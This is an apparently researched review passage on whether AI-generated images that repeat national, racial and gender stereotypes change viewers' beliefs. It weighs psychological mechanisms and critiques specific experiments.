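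People seem to give examples more weight than they deserve. The encyclopedia entry *News Effects* describes a 1994 experiment in which Gibson and Zillmann had people read a magazine article about carjacking. The article stated, in words or in percentages, that fewer than 1% of carjackings were fatal and about 75% caused only trivial injuries. It also described two cases in detail. Readers whose two cases were extremely violent grossly overestimated how often carjackings kill or cripple people, despite having been given the correct information. The error was larger among people who answered a week later.

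If pictures work like those two cases, a caption stating that few Mexicans wear sombreros may not help much. But *News Effects* attributes such results partly to vividness. In another experiment it describes, a health broadcast with shocking images of melanoma raised viewers' sense of risk two weeks later more than one with sanitised images did. A picture of a cheerful man in a sombrero is far less memorable than a killing or a shocking image of melanoma, so it probably has a weaker effect.

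Viewers may also refuse to generalise from an example they consider atypical. *Effects of atypical exemplars on racial beliefs* reports three experiments with 282 students on how successful, well-liked African Americans affected white people's beliefs about African Americans as a whole. Thinking of such a person beforehand made participants perceive more discrimination in society. The effect disappeared when they first considered that the person was not typical of the group, which would correspond to a weight of zero in the formula.

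By the same formula, a viewer who starts at 90%, again based on ten cases, drops to 75% after seeing the feature in only three of six pictures.

### Bringing a stereotype to mind

A picture could affect a viewer's judgement without teaching them anything, through priming, which is a temporary increase in how easily an idea comes to mind. A slide that shows a Mexican in a sombrero activates both ideas together, and for a while afterwards, thinking of one more readily brings up the other. A viewer who judges Mexicans during that time may rely on whatever comes to mind first.

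In *Effects of Right-Wing Populist Political Advertising on Implicit and Explicit Stereotypes*, Arendt, Marquart and Matthes (2015) showed 186 participants none, two, four or six political adverts that linked foreigners to crime. The adverts did not change participants' stated beliefs, but they strengthened the implicit association between foreigners and crime, even in participants who rejected the message. The researchers argue that this happens because people can decide not to endorse a thought but cannot easily stop it from occurring.

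Priming requires an association that already exists, so it should work best for famous stereotypes, such as Mexicans and sombreros. Counting should have the largest effect on nationalities the viewer knows little about. Priming should also fade quickly, while remembered cases could affect an estimate for as long as the viewer remembers them. AlDahoul and colleagues asked participants for their estimates of beards right after they saw the six pictures, so either mechanism could explain a shift.

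The two explanations also differ over how many pictures it takes. Arendt and colleagues expected a few adverts to have about as much effect as many, because an association is either reactivated or not. In the experiment reported in *Toward a Dose-Response Account of Media Priming*, 351 participants read one of nine doses of stereotyped newspaper content and then estimated how things are in reality. The effect appeared only above a threshold and became smaller again at very high doses. Neither explanation predicts that decline, whether the effect is supposed to grow with each exposure or to be either present or absent.

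Some well-known priming results have failed to replicate. In 1979, Srull and Wyer reported that people who had worked with hostile material then judged a stranger to be about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. When many laboratories repeated the experiment for the *Registered Replication Report*, the difference was only 0.08 points, and a second measure showed an equal difference in the opposite direction. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues also failed to detect the effect in a follow-up, and advised against putting more resources into that method. Those experiments tested whether exposure to hostility in general would affect judgements of someone unrelated. A picture that pairs a nationality with a marker connects the two more directly, so the failed replications do not rule out an effect, but they make large effects from brief exposure less plausible.

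The split between implicit and stated beliefs is not reliable either. Müller and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Priming effects of emotion based group stigmatization in the news*, where a single exposure changed stated evaluations of a group but not implicit ones.

An idea that comes to mind easily can also serve as a standard of comparison. That would produce contrast, which may explain why real candidates did worse after participants saw the AI faces in the experiment by Alvero and colleagues. For example, someone who has just seen six images of Mexicans in sombreros might think a Mexican accountant in a suit looks unusually un-Mexican.

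### Seeing a group as all alike

People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, which psychologists call out-group homogeneity. AI-generated images could strengthen this tendency. A viewer who sees several people of one nationality with similar faces, clothes and surroundings might conclude that people of that nationality vary little. After meeting or reading about one of them, the viewer may then assume that the others are the same.

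This differs from counting because viewers' beliefs about how varied a group is can change while their estimate of how common a trait is stays the same. Imagine two sets of six pictures of Iranian men, with three bearded men in each set. In the first set, the bearded men look nearly identical, and so do the clean-shaven ones. In the second, all six differ in age, build, clothes and setting. If viewers only count, both sets should lead to the same estimate of how many Iranian men have beards. If uniformity also matters, people who saw the first set should describe Iranians as more alike than people who saw the second do, for example by giving a narrower range when they guess the ages or incomes of the next ten Iranians they might meet.

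The beard experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues could not separate these effects, because the share of beards and the variety of the pictures changed together.

Believing that a group is uniform could also make each example more influential. If all members of a nationality seem alike, a viewer may treat a picture of one as evidence about everyone. Six similar pictures might therefore do harm by making the viewer more willing to generalize from a seventh.

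### Seeing the same thing again

Seeing the same picture repeatedly could make it more believable, even without any new example. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, tested this by showing participants a series of real photographs and AI-generated images. Participants later saw those images again, mixed with new ones, and judged whether each showed something real. They rated the repeated images as more credible than the new ones, whether the images were real or generated, and across different categories of image. Tel Aviv University, which led the study, reports in *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* that repetition had a stronger effect on participants who generally rated images as less credible.

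The result concerns whether a picture shows a real person, place or event. Someone can accept that a man in a sombrero is real and still know that most Mexicans don't dress like him. Repetition would have to work with another mechanism to change a belief about Mexicans. For instance, it might lead viewers to give AI images more weight when they count examples. If the weight in the earlier illustration rose from one fifth to one half, the estimate would rise from 64% to 69%, even though the viewer had seen no more Mexicans.

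Participants also saw the same images again, whereas a generator usually produces a new picture that repeats a theme, such as a particular hat. There is no direct evidence here on whether a repeated theme works as well as a repeated picture, but research on written claims gives the idea some support. People rate statements as truer when they have seen them before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. One explanation is that familiar material is easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Another is that repetition strengthens the links between concepts in memory. Grinfeld and colleagues leave open whether either explanation applies to pictures.

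*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies, with 31,184 participants, of whether repeating a statement makes it seem truer. After correction for signs of publication bias, the effect was 0.37 on a measure similar to Cohen's d. Repeating the meaning in different words worked at least as well as repeating the exact sentence, though only 16 of the 366 estimates tested this. The effect was still present in studies that waited more than a week before testing people, so it should last longer than the effect of priming.

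Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, then asked them a week later to rate how true the statements were. Ratings rose with repetition, but the second encounter produced the largest increase, and each later one added less.

A picture can also make the words beside it more believable. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment in which people judged claims, including one about the ancestry of macadamia nuts. They accepted claims more often when a photograph of the subject appeared alongside, although a photograph of nuts is no evidence of their ancestry. The sombrero on the Oslo trainer's slide might likewise make a dubious sentence about Mexican customers easier to accept, even if nobody draws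 a conclusion from the hat.

### Slow learning from the media

Cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed for television, holds that people who spend years with a medium gradually come to believe that the world resembles what it shows. Most pictures have no noticeable effect individually, but in this theory their effects add up. Viewers may forget where they saw a particular scene and still keep the general impression.

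That impression can extend beyond what the pictures show. A viewer who has seen hundreds of generated images of Nigerians in villages may come to think that few Nigerians work in offices, although none of the pictures was about office work. Cultivation may turn out to be ordinary counting over a longer period, but it differs in predicting that six pictures in one session will have almost no effect and that heavy users' beliefs will differ from light users'.

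In *Effects of Long-Term Exposure to News Stereotypes on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, Arendt and Northup (2015) applied the idea to news in three studies in the United States and Austria. They proposed that regular exposure to stereotyped coverage shapes people's automatic feelings about a group, and that people then draw on those feelings when stating an opinion. In *A Newspaper's Effect on the Strength of Automatic Associations in Memory*, Arendt (2012) examined a newspaper that consistently over-represented foreigners as criminals. Arendt and colleagues later summarised that work as showing that the effect on automatic associations required a minimum amount of exposure.

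Comparisons of heavy and light users can't show on their own whether exposure changed beliefs, because the beliefs may have come first. People who already dislike foreigners, for example, may choose a newspaper that reports crimes by foreigners. Exposure to generated images is also hard to measure, because few people could say how many they saw last month.

### Reasons to expect little or no effect

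Many viewers already hold the stereotype. In the counting illustration, someone who starts with an estimate of 95%, based on ten remembered cases, reaches only 97% after seeing six pictures that all show the feature. The images with the most obvious clichés may therefore change viewers' estimates the least. They could still maintain the belief or bring it to mind when it could do harm, but an experiment that measures increases in the estimate would find almost no effect.

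Viewers may also discount images they recognize as AI-generated. In Alvero and colleagues' study, the people who rated the faces could generally tell AI-generated ones from real ones. Participants in the hiring experiment did not have to classify the faces, so it is unclear whether they noticed or cared. Viewers who noticed would give each picture less weight when counting examples, but the pictures might still prime them. According to Arendt and colleagues, earlier research suggests that people can limit the effect on implicit associations if they reject a message as they see it, and that doubting it later works less well. Few people would do this for every image they see.

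Research on repeated statements also gives mixed support for labels. Ye and colleagues found that clear signs of falsehood, such as feedback that a statement was wrong, could remove or reverse the tendency for repetition to make statements seem truer. Neither simple labels nor general warnings that some statements might be false reliably reduced this effect, although only five estimates tested the labels. The effect was much weaker when people judged each statement's truth the first time they saw it. An "AI-generated" label is a weaker signal than any of these corrections, because it indicates how the picture was made, not whether Mexicans dress that way.

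A cliché can also be so obvious that people resist it. If viewers suspect that a picture is influencing them, they may adjust their judgment to compensate, perhaps too much. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which Koch and Zerback repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times within a newspaper article. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief. A koala in the foreground of an Australian politician's portrait may provoke the same resistance, while pine trees behind a Finnish office worker probably won't. Subtle markers could therefore change beliefs more than ridiculous ones.

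Personal acquaintance should protect people too. In the earlier table, someone who remembers a hundred cases moves only from 60% to 62%, even at full weight. Someone who has spent two years in Monterrey also knows what Mexicans wear to work and can recognise the sombrero as festival dress. Acquaintance may protect less against the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which repeated statements seemed truer even to people with the relevant knowledge.

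Finally, people may barely look at the images. Arendt and colleagues cite research showing that political posters reach up to about 85% of the population but get only a few seconds of attention. A slide in a sales meeting may get no more attention than that.

The table below lists what to expect if each mechanism is the main one. Where the theory is unclear, the entry is a reasonable guess.

| Mechanism | Dose | Duration | "AI-generated" label | Prior knowledge |
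|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting examples | More pictures shift estimates further, in shrinking steps | As long as the viewer remembers the cases | Reduces the shift | Little-known nationalities shift most |
| Priming | A few pictures are enough | Fades quickly | May change stated answers more than implicit ones | Works best for familiar stereotypes |
| Perceived uniformity | Requires several similar pictures | Unclear, but could outlast priming | Helps if viewers blame the generator for the sameness | Strongest when the viewer knows few members |
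| Repetition | The second viewing adds most | More than a week, judging by written statements | May help little | Gives limited protection |
| Cultivation | Requires months or years of exposure | Long-lasting | Helps little if viewers forget the source | Weaker with personal acquaintance |

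## What have experiments with AI-generated images found?

In 2024, AlDahoul and colleagues described their beard experiment and three similar studies as the first randomised trial of how AI-generated faces affect viewers. Other researchers have tested whom people pick as a likely financial manager, how strongly people associate men with brilliance, and which job applicants they would interview. The results conflict. Seeing six pictures changed people's estimates of how common beards are, but seeing 48 pictures of men and women in stereotypical jobs did not strengthen an implicit association. The researchers did not ask about a nationality in any of these experiments, and AlDahoul and colleagues asked about people from a particular region in only two of their studies.

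### Estimates after six pictures

AlDahoul and colleagues recruited native English speakers living in the US through Prolific, an online panel. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting data. Each participant looked at six faces, answered a few questions about each, and then estimated a percentage.

| Participants estimated | Stereotyped pictures | Varied pictures |
|---|---|---|
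| Share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists who are White | Six White people | One person from each of six races |
| Share of US accountants, mathematicians or tailors who are men | Six men | Three men and three women |
| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Men with varying amounts of facial hair |
| Share of Middle Eastern women who wear head covers | Six women with head covers | Three women with head covers and three without |

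Stable Diffusion XL generated the stereotyped pictures. The varied ones came from versions of the model that the researchers had retrained to show a wider range of people. For each question, a separate group of 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

Compared with that group, people who saw the varied pictures gave less stereotyped estimates in all four studies, and people who saw the stereotyped pictures gave more stereotyped estimates in three. The exception was the question about White people, where seeing six White faces made no significant difference. The preprint shows the answers as box plots with significance tests but gives no averages or effect sizes in its text, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size. *Scientific Reports* published the paper in 2025.

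The counting formula may explain the exception. If a viewer's initial estimate is 70% White, based on ten remembered cases, it rises to 81% after six White faces but falls to 50% after six faces of which only one is White. The varied set has the larger effect because it differs more from what the viewer expected, although both sets get the same weight.

A less stereotyped estimate is not always more accurate. AlDahoul and colleagues count lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but only one in six faces in the varied job pictures was White, and far more than a sixth of American dietitians are White. Such pictures could push a fairly good guess below the true figure. The researchers did not compare the estimates for beards and head covers with real shares. A single figure for the Middle East would also hide large differences between countries. Iranian law has required women to cover their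 hair for decades, while many Lebanese women don't cover theirs. A participant who gives a higher figure after seeing six head covers may have changed their mind about Middle Eastern women, or may just be thinking of Iran instead of Lebanon.

Participants also had to describe the facial hair or head covers first, which made the study's purpose easy to guess. People who don't know the answer may repeat what they just saw or give the number they think the researchers want. The comparison group had no such hint, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the questions rather than new beliefs about the Middle East.

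### Does an "AI-generated" label help?

In each study, some participants read that AI had generated the pictures, and others read that an artist had produced them. The two groups' estimates did not differ significantly, whether the pictures were stereotyped or varied. AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the content of the pictures caused the effect, whatever their source.

This result suggests that labelling images as AI-generated may not protect viewers, but the comparison was only with images credited to an artist. An artist's picture of a bearded man is no better as evidence about the Middle East than a generator's, so even sensible viewers who pay close attention to where pictures come from should discount both and give similar estimates. To find out whether people discount AI images, researchers would have to tell the comparison group that the pictures were photographs of real men.

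The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the label has no effect. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5), so they could easily have missed a slight reduction in the pictures' influence.

### Choosing a likely financial manager

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, mostly used tasks such as judging whether a group of faces looked happy or sad, but their third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion. Its 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. One group then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men, while the other group saw fractals, which are abstract geometric patterns. Both groups then made the same kind of choice again.

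Participants chose a White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the AI images and 38.2% afterwards. In the fractal group, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The effect size was 0.46, close to what Cohen called medium.

The groups started four percentage points apart, and the group that started higher then rose. The starting gap probably doesn't explain that rise, because a group that starts unusually high by chance tends to fall back towards the average at the next measurement. Measuring the same people before and after is also an advantage over the beard study, which could only compare different people.

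If participants' choices had fully matched the pictures they had seen, the share of White men chosen would have risen from 32.4% to 85%. The actual rise was about a ninth of that. Even this may overstate the change in belief, because participants had to pick one answer. A small change in belief could switch the choice of someone who found a White man and an Asian woman almost equally plausible.

Fractals are a weak comparison because they contain no people. They show that doing the task twice doesn't produce the change by itself, but photographs of real financial managers, 85% of them White men, might have had the same effect as the AI-generated images. Participants may also have taken the pictures of financial managers as a guide to how the researchers wanted them to choose.

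### Associating men with brilliance

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, found much less. In three studies, they asked 1,881 people in the United States to test what looked like a new image generator. Participants chose prompts such as "physicist" and "nurse" from a menu, saw four pictures for each, and said how many looked like real photographs. The researchers had made the pictures beforehand with Stable Diffusion XL so they could control how many men and women each participant saw.

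The pictures covered twelve jobs, six that people associate with men and six with women. In the fully stereotyped version, all four physicists were men and all four nurses were women. In a milder version, at least three of the four pictures for each job fitted the stereotype. A balanced version had two men and two women for every job, and a counter-stereotypical one had only female physicists and only male nurses. A control group saw neutral pictures, such as a bird or a DVD.

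The fully stereotyped version was fairly close to what the generator produces by default. When the prompt didn't mention gender, at least 75% of the pictures for each job showed the expected gender. Only 2% of the software developers pictured were women, compared with 20.3% of those in the US workforce.

Participants then took an IAT that paired men and women with words for brilliance, such as "genius", and for friendliness, such as "outgoing". A positive score meant that the person associated brilliance with men. The first study had 833 participants. In its results below, a positive d means that the association was weaker than in the group that saw neutral objects.

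| Pictures | Average IAT score | Reduction, d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral objects only | 0.20 | | |
| Fully stereotyped | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.27 |
| Mostly stereotyped | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.09 to 0.34 |
| Balanced | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.14 |
| Counter-stereotypical | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.07 to 0.50 |

Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen the association. The groups that saw them scored slightly lower than the control group, though that difference could easily be chance. The interval for the fully stereotyped pictures includes increases of up to about 0.16, so the study is good evidence against a medium effect but doesn't rule out a small one.

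The counter-stereotypical pictures weakened the association in the first study, but the evidence for this effect became less convincing when the researchers repeated the experiment. Compared with the group that saw neutral objects, the association was lower by 0.29 in the first study and 0.13 in the second, but higher by 0.08 in the third. Only the first difference was statistically significant. The simple average reduction across the three studies is about 0.11. Because the studies had groups of similar size, a rough 95% interval for that average runs from −0.01 to 0.24, so the true effect could be small or zero.

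The second study also had a group that took the IAT without seeing any pictures. Compared with that group, the counter-stereotypical pictures reduced the association by 0.21, which was only just significant (P = 0.049). Sim and colleagues count this as a replication in their abstract, but it would be a failure to replicate if judged only by the comparison with neutral objects. They ran the third study in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration, and suggest that participants were tired of news about diversity policies and AI. The study didn't test this, and three noisy measurements of a small effect could produce the same results.

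Stated beliefs did not change either. In the first study, participants rated how much they agreed with eight statements, including one that a genius-level IQ is more common among males. Their answers were similar whichever pictures they had seen, as were their answers when asked directly whether genius and friendliness are more typical of men or women.

The subgroups that seemed to respond more strongly differed between the two studies. In the first, people who often used image generators had lower IAT scores after seeing balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures, and age made no difference. In the second, counter-stereotypical pictures had more effect on older people, and use of generators made no difference. In both studies, frequent users also expressed more sexist views. The images they see may have caused this, or people with such views may be more likely to use image generators, and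 the studies can't distinguish the two.

The researchers gave some participants from the first study the IAT again about ten weeks later. They put the details in an online appendix and reported no result in the paper itself.

### Why didn't 48 stereotyped pictures matter?

Sim and colleagues suggest that a short exposure could not strengthen an already strong association. That may be part of the explanation, but the control group's average score was 0.20 on a test that runs from −2 to 2, so most people could have scored much higher. Each participant also saw 48 pictures of people at work, eight times as many as in the beard study, so the exposure was not especially small.

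The test was also only loosely related to the pictures. The fully stereotyped and counter-stereotypical groups each saw 24 men and 24 women, and only the jobs differed. For the pictures to affect the score, a viewer had to link women to physics, physics to brilliance, and therefore women to brilliance. The Google image experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues used an IAT about science and the liberal arts, which is much closer to pictures of occupations. In that experiment, the images did raise scores.

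### What do users want generators to show?

In their third study, Sim and colleagues also asked participants how a generator should portray men and women at work. The choices were:

| Preferred policy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Match the real proportions in each job | 44% |
| Show equal numbers of men and women | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| Show more women than there really are, to reduce inequality | 4% |
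| Exaggerate the real differences | 1.3% |

Hardly anyone wanted pictures that exaggerated the stereotype, which generators often produce, or pictures that countered it. The counter-stereotypical pictures were the only ones that weakened the association in any of the studies. A company that adopted them would go against its users' wishes, and there may be no benefit.

Most women in the control group preferred image generators to show real proportions, while most women who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures preferred equal numbers. Most men in every group preferred real proportions. So the pictures may have changed some people's opinions about image generators without changing their opinions about who is brilliant.

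The most popular policy would be hard to apply to nationalities, because most national markers have no official statistics to match.

### Judging real applicants after AI-generated ones

In a hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues that did not depend on a stereotype, participants chose candidates for a customer service role. They all first rated the same four candidates. They then rated twelve real candidates, the same for everyone, mixed with eight profiles that had very attractive AI-generated faces, ordinary faces or retouched ones, depending on the participant's group. Each profile's written qualifications were the same in every group.

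Participants who had seen AI faces advanced fewer of the twelve real candidates to an interview than those who had seen ordinary photographs. They also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness. Of the three differences, the one in trustworthiness has the strongest statistical evidence (P = 0.007). The difference in interview decisions is equivalent to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.15, which is small even for social psychology.

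Participants rated profiles with AI-generated faces slightly higher for hireability and trustworthiness than the same profiles with ordinary photographs. The AI faces therefore did not simply make participants suspicious or irritable. The interview rate was also higher for profiles with AI-generated faces, at 84.8% compared with 82.5%, but this difference could be due to chance.

The retouched photographs had no such effect on the real candidates, who advanced 78.2% of the time in that group and 77.4% in the group with ordinary photographs. This doesn't prove that AI images do something that edited photographs don't, because the retouching only smoothed and brightened the skin, which raised the faces' attractiveness by 0.127 points on an automated scale from 1 to 5. Human raters had given the AI faces an average attractiveness of 5.75 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.99 for the ordinary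 photographs. The AI group therefore saw much more attractive people, and photographs of real fashion models might have done the same harm to the other candidates. Alvero and colleagues used almost 15,000 photographs of fashion models as a benchmark when they audited image generators, but did not include any in the hiring experiment.

The AI faces were also more attractive than a typical generated face. In the audit, raters gave the photographs an average of 3.10 and the output of the highest-rated generator 5.16. The researchers chose the experiment's faces for their even higher scores, and they warn against assuming that ordinary output from every generator would have the same effect.

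In the audit, all three automated measures of attractiveness ranked faces from prompts for Nigerians last among the 14 racial, ethnic and national labels. If contrast lowers the ratings of real people, recruiters might rate Nigerian applicants lower after seeing the more attractive faces that generators produce for other groups. But a recruiter who had seen only AI-generated Nigerians would be comparing the applicants with less attractive faces. The experiment does not show which would happen, because it did not test whether the effect depends on the nationality of the faces.

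### Written descriptions instead of pictures

Text from a language model can also carry stereotypes, but its effect on readers differed from that of pictures. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 participants. Participants saw photographs of young White men and women and picked traits from a list to describe their first impression of each person. In the first two experiments, they picked two traits from a list of six. The researchers used ratings of how strongly people associate each of 48 traits with men or women to score how stereotyped the choices were.

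Participants judged 24 faces on their own, then 24 new ones with advice they thought came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose the advice, which was two highlighted traits with no explanation. In the others, the language model GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each person from traits the researchers supplied.

Stereotyped advice made people's choices more stereotyped. Counter-stereotypical advice removed the stereotype from their choices and even reversed it, but had less influence overall. It was more persuasive when GPT-3.5 wrote it out as a description.

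The pattern for pictures is almost the opposite. Varied faces changed estimates in all four studies by AlDahoul and colleagues, and stereotyped faces in three. In the first study by Sim and colleagues, only counter-stereotypical pictures had a detectable effect on the IAT. The difference may arise because people accept advice more readily when it agrees with them, whereas an example that matches what they expect gives them little reason to change their estimate.

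The experiments on text also measured something closer to obedience than to belief. In the first two, participants saw the advice while they chose and had no later round without it. They could follow "the AI's" suggestion for each woman without changing any belief about women. The strong effect therefore doesn't show that text changes stereotypes more than pictures do.

The participants in the text experiments were more varied than those in most of the image studies, which used people in the United States. In the first text experiment, 68% of the 203 participants reported being nationals of non-English-speaking countries. The second aimed to replicate the main findings with 191 participants, mostly from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Ireland. The effects of advice are therefore unlikely to be limited to Americans, although the researchers did not compare nationalities.

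### Why do the results disagree?

The experiments differ in how closely the final question matched the pictures:

| Experiment | The stereotyped pictures showed | Participants judged | Shift towards the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and colleagues, beards | Bearded Middle Eastern men | How many Middle Eastern men have beards | Yes |
| Glickman and Sharot | Mostly White male financial managers | Who is likely to be a financial manager | Yes |
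| Sim and colleagues | Men and women in stereotypical jobs | Whether brilliance goes with men | None detected |

Participants' answers changed when they could answer by recalling what the pictures showed, but not when they had to draw a further conclusion. On this reading, seeing a few sombreros might raise someone's estimate of how many Mexicans wear one without making that person think Mexicans are old-fashioned.

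But the studies also use different types of measures. Frequency estimates and forced choices seem to change more readily than implicit associations or endorsed beliefs. This may be because few Americans have ever wondered, for example, what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards, so most estimate it from whatever comes to mind. Many people have already thought about whether men are more often geniuses than women, and some would be embarrassed to agree. Forscher and colleagues found across hundreds of studies that implicit associations are hard to shift, and noise in the IAT makes small changes hard to detect.

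These experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the measures that changed were also the ones that matched the pictures. Researchers would have to measure the same feature in different ways. For example, they could show people pictures of male physicists, then ask what share of physicists are men and give an IAT that pairs men with physics. If only the estimate changed, the type of measure would be the better explanation.

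People's existing beliefs also matter. Stereotyped pictures mostly confirm what people expect, while varied ones contradict it. That could explain why stereotyped pictures had no detectable effect on estimates of White workers or on the association with brilliance. Vlasceanu and Amodio found a similar pattern with image search results. A difference between a stereotyped group and a counter-stereotypical group is therefore not enough to show that stereotypes do harm. In the first study by Sim and colleagues, the fully stereotyped group scored higher than the counter-stereotypical one, but comparison with the control group showed that this was only because the counter-stereotypical pictures had lowered the score.

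Finally, the answers may not reflect beliefs at all, especially in the beard study, where the purpose was easy to guess. Like the estimates, an IAT is taken soon after people see the pictures, but adjusting response times to please a researcher is harder than typing a higher number. The experiments found that the estimates changed and the IAT scores did not, as would happen if participants were only trying to be helpful.

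A convincing cover story makes participants less likely to guess a study's purpose. Sim and colleagues, whose participants thought they were testing a generator, found no harm from stereotyped pictures. Alvero and colleagues, whose participants thought they were choosing job candidates, found a small effect of attractive pictures. Guessing the purpose therefore can't easily explain every positive result, but it remains a serious concern for the beard study, which comes closest of these experiments to testing national stereotypes.

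### Would ordinary photographs have the same effect?

None of these experiments compared AI-generated pictures with photographs that were alike in every other way. The comparison groups saw neutral objects, fractals, real people who were much less attractive, or no pictures at all. Such comparisons can show that a set of pictures affects viewers, but not whether it matters that AI made them.

Matching is important because AI-generated and real faces differ in ways that could affect an experiment's results. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* reports that participants in a memory test recognised AI faces better than human ones and found them more attractive. They could also tell the two apart better than chance. If people remember AI faces better, those faces might have more influence on their later estimates of how common a feature is. An experiment that compared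 memorable AI faces with less memorable photographs could then find a larger effect for AI, even if equally memorable photographs would have had the same effect.

Research on other media suggests that pictures not made by AI can also have these effects. In *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024), AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with magazine covers and film posters, each with 600 participants in the United States. In one, people saw eight fashion magazine covers with only White models, eight with a racially diverse set of models, or no covers. They then rated how strongly they associated words such as "beautiful" and "classy" with each racial group. The researchers put unrelated questions between the covers, which should have made the purpose less obvious than in an experiment that asks six questions in a row about beards.

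AlDahoul and colleagues broadly found evidence that diverse AI-generated faces can reduce bias against minorities and that uniform ones may reinforce it. The experiments with Google images fit this pattern too. The simplest explanation is that people respond to what a picture shows, whether it is a photograph or AI-generated. If so, a stock photograph of a man in a sombrero would have affected the trainer's forty colleagues in Oslo as much as an AI-generated one, and AI would matter mainly because it can cheaply produce many pictures of the same few stereotypes.

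## Do the findings carry over to nationality, and do the effects last?

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have shown people AI-generated images stereotyping a named nationality and then measured their view of it. The beard and head-cover studies by AlDahoul and colleagues come closest, but they concern a region, not a nationality. Research on news, television and image search can help answer the question if viewers respond to what a picture shows regardless of who or what made it.

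Zhu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Tourism destination stereotypes and generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) generated images*, conclude that AI images of ten tourist destinations look very alike and reinforce stereotypes of those places. They analysed the images but didn't test whether seeing them changes what people believe, so "reinforce" can only mean that the images repeat the stereotypes.

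In interviews for *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), 17 people described what they imagined for a few prompts, then compared this with pictures from three image generators. The interviewers revealed only at the end that the pictures were AI-generated. The study recorded what people thought of the pictures, but it didn't measure whether the pictures changed their views of the groups shown.

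*Refugee Characteristics and Public Attitudes* (Kulic, Clerici and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Italy that used pictures to study support for asylum seekers. The presence of children raised support strongly, lower social class also raised it, and ethnicity made no significant difference. But deciding whether to help a particular asylum seeker is different from learning something about a nationality, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of images that stereotype nationalities.

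### One news article about Turks or Greeks

The news experiment by Müller and colleagues is closer to how people encounter national stereotypes in everyday life. Each of 2,139 people in Germany read one real article, chosen at random from 638 that German news sites had published in 2022. Every article mentioned Turks or Greeks at least twice, often in passing, in stories about sport, politics or history.

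The researchers scored each article by whether the words around the group's name suggested fear, such as "crime", or admiration, such as "successful". Words closer to the name counted for more. The weight of a word p words away was:

$$w(p) = w_0\, e^{-\lambda p}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{23}$$

The weight halved with every 23 words of distance, the average length of a sentence, so "crime" right beside "Turks" counted twice as much as "crime" one sentence later.

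After reading an article, participants answered questions about the group and took an Implicit Association Test (IAT). The table shows how their answers differed for each extra point the article scored towards admiration.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference | 89% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit evaluation | No fixed ends | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.09 |
| Negative traits ascribed to the group | 1 to 101 | −0.67 | −1.34 to −0.08 |
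| General warmth towards the group | 1 to 101 | 0.32 | −0.59 to 1.20 |
| Admiration | 1 to 7 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Fear | 1 to 7 | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.01 |
| Reluctance to approach or learn about the group | 1 to 7 | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.02 |

People who read more admiring articles described the group slightly more favorably, for example as more competent, and perhaps admired it a little more, but nothing else clearly changed.

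Even the change in traits is doubtful. It equals about 0.03 standard deviations per point of the score, while the researchers had set 0.1 as the smallest effect of interest. They still call the change non-trivial, and articles several points apart would produce a larger one. But the result could also be a false positive. If the articles had no effect and the six outcomes were independent, at least one of the six 89% intervals would still exclude zero about half the time.

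Participants' ratings depended far more on the nationality than on the article. Those who answered about Greeks gave ratings about 11 points better on the trait scale than those who answered about Turks, and a single article with a few ominous words could do little to change that gap.

This was a hard test of the idea that media stereotypes affect people, because the differences between the articles were subtle. Müller and colleagues note that experiments with overt stereotypes, such as crime reports that emphasise a suspect's ethnicity, have consistently changed attitudes. A sombrero that fills half a slide is more overt than the word "conflict" two sentences after "Turks", so the results are more relevant to markers that viewers hardly notice, such as pine trees behind a Finnish office worker. They suggest that one exposure to such markers is unlikely to change how much viewers like Finns.

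### Four minutes of videos about China

Attitudes to a country can shift quickly when the material is more direct. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of the TikTok app and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included real videos by influencers who portray China positively. Others included videos from Chinese state media, and a comparison group saw only videos unrelated to China or politics. A fifth of the participants had to watch every video, and the rest could skip any they didn't like.

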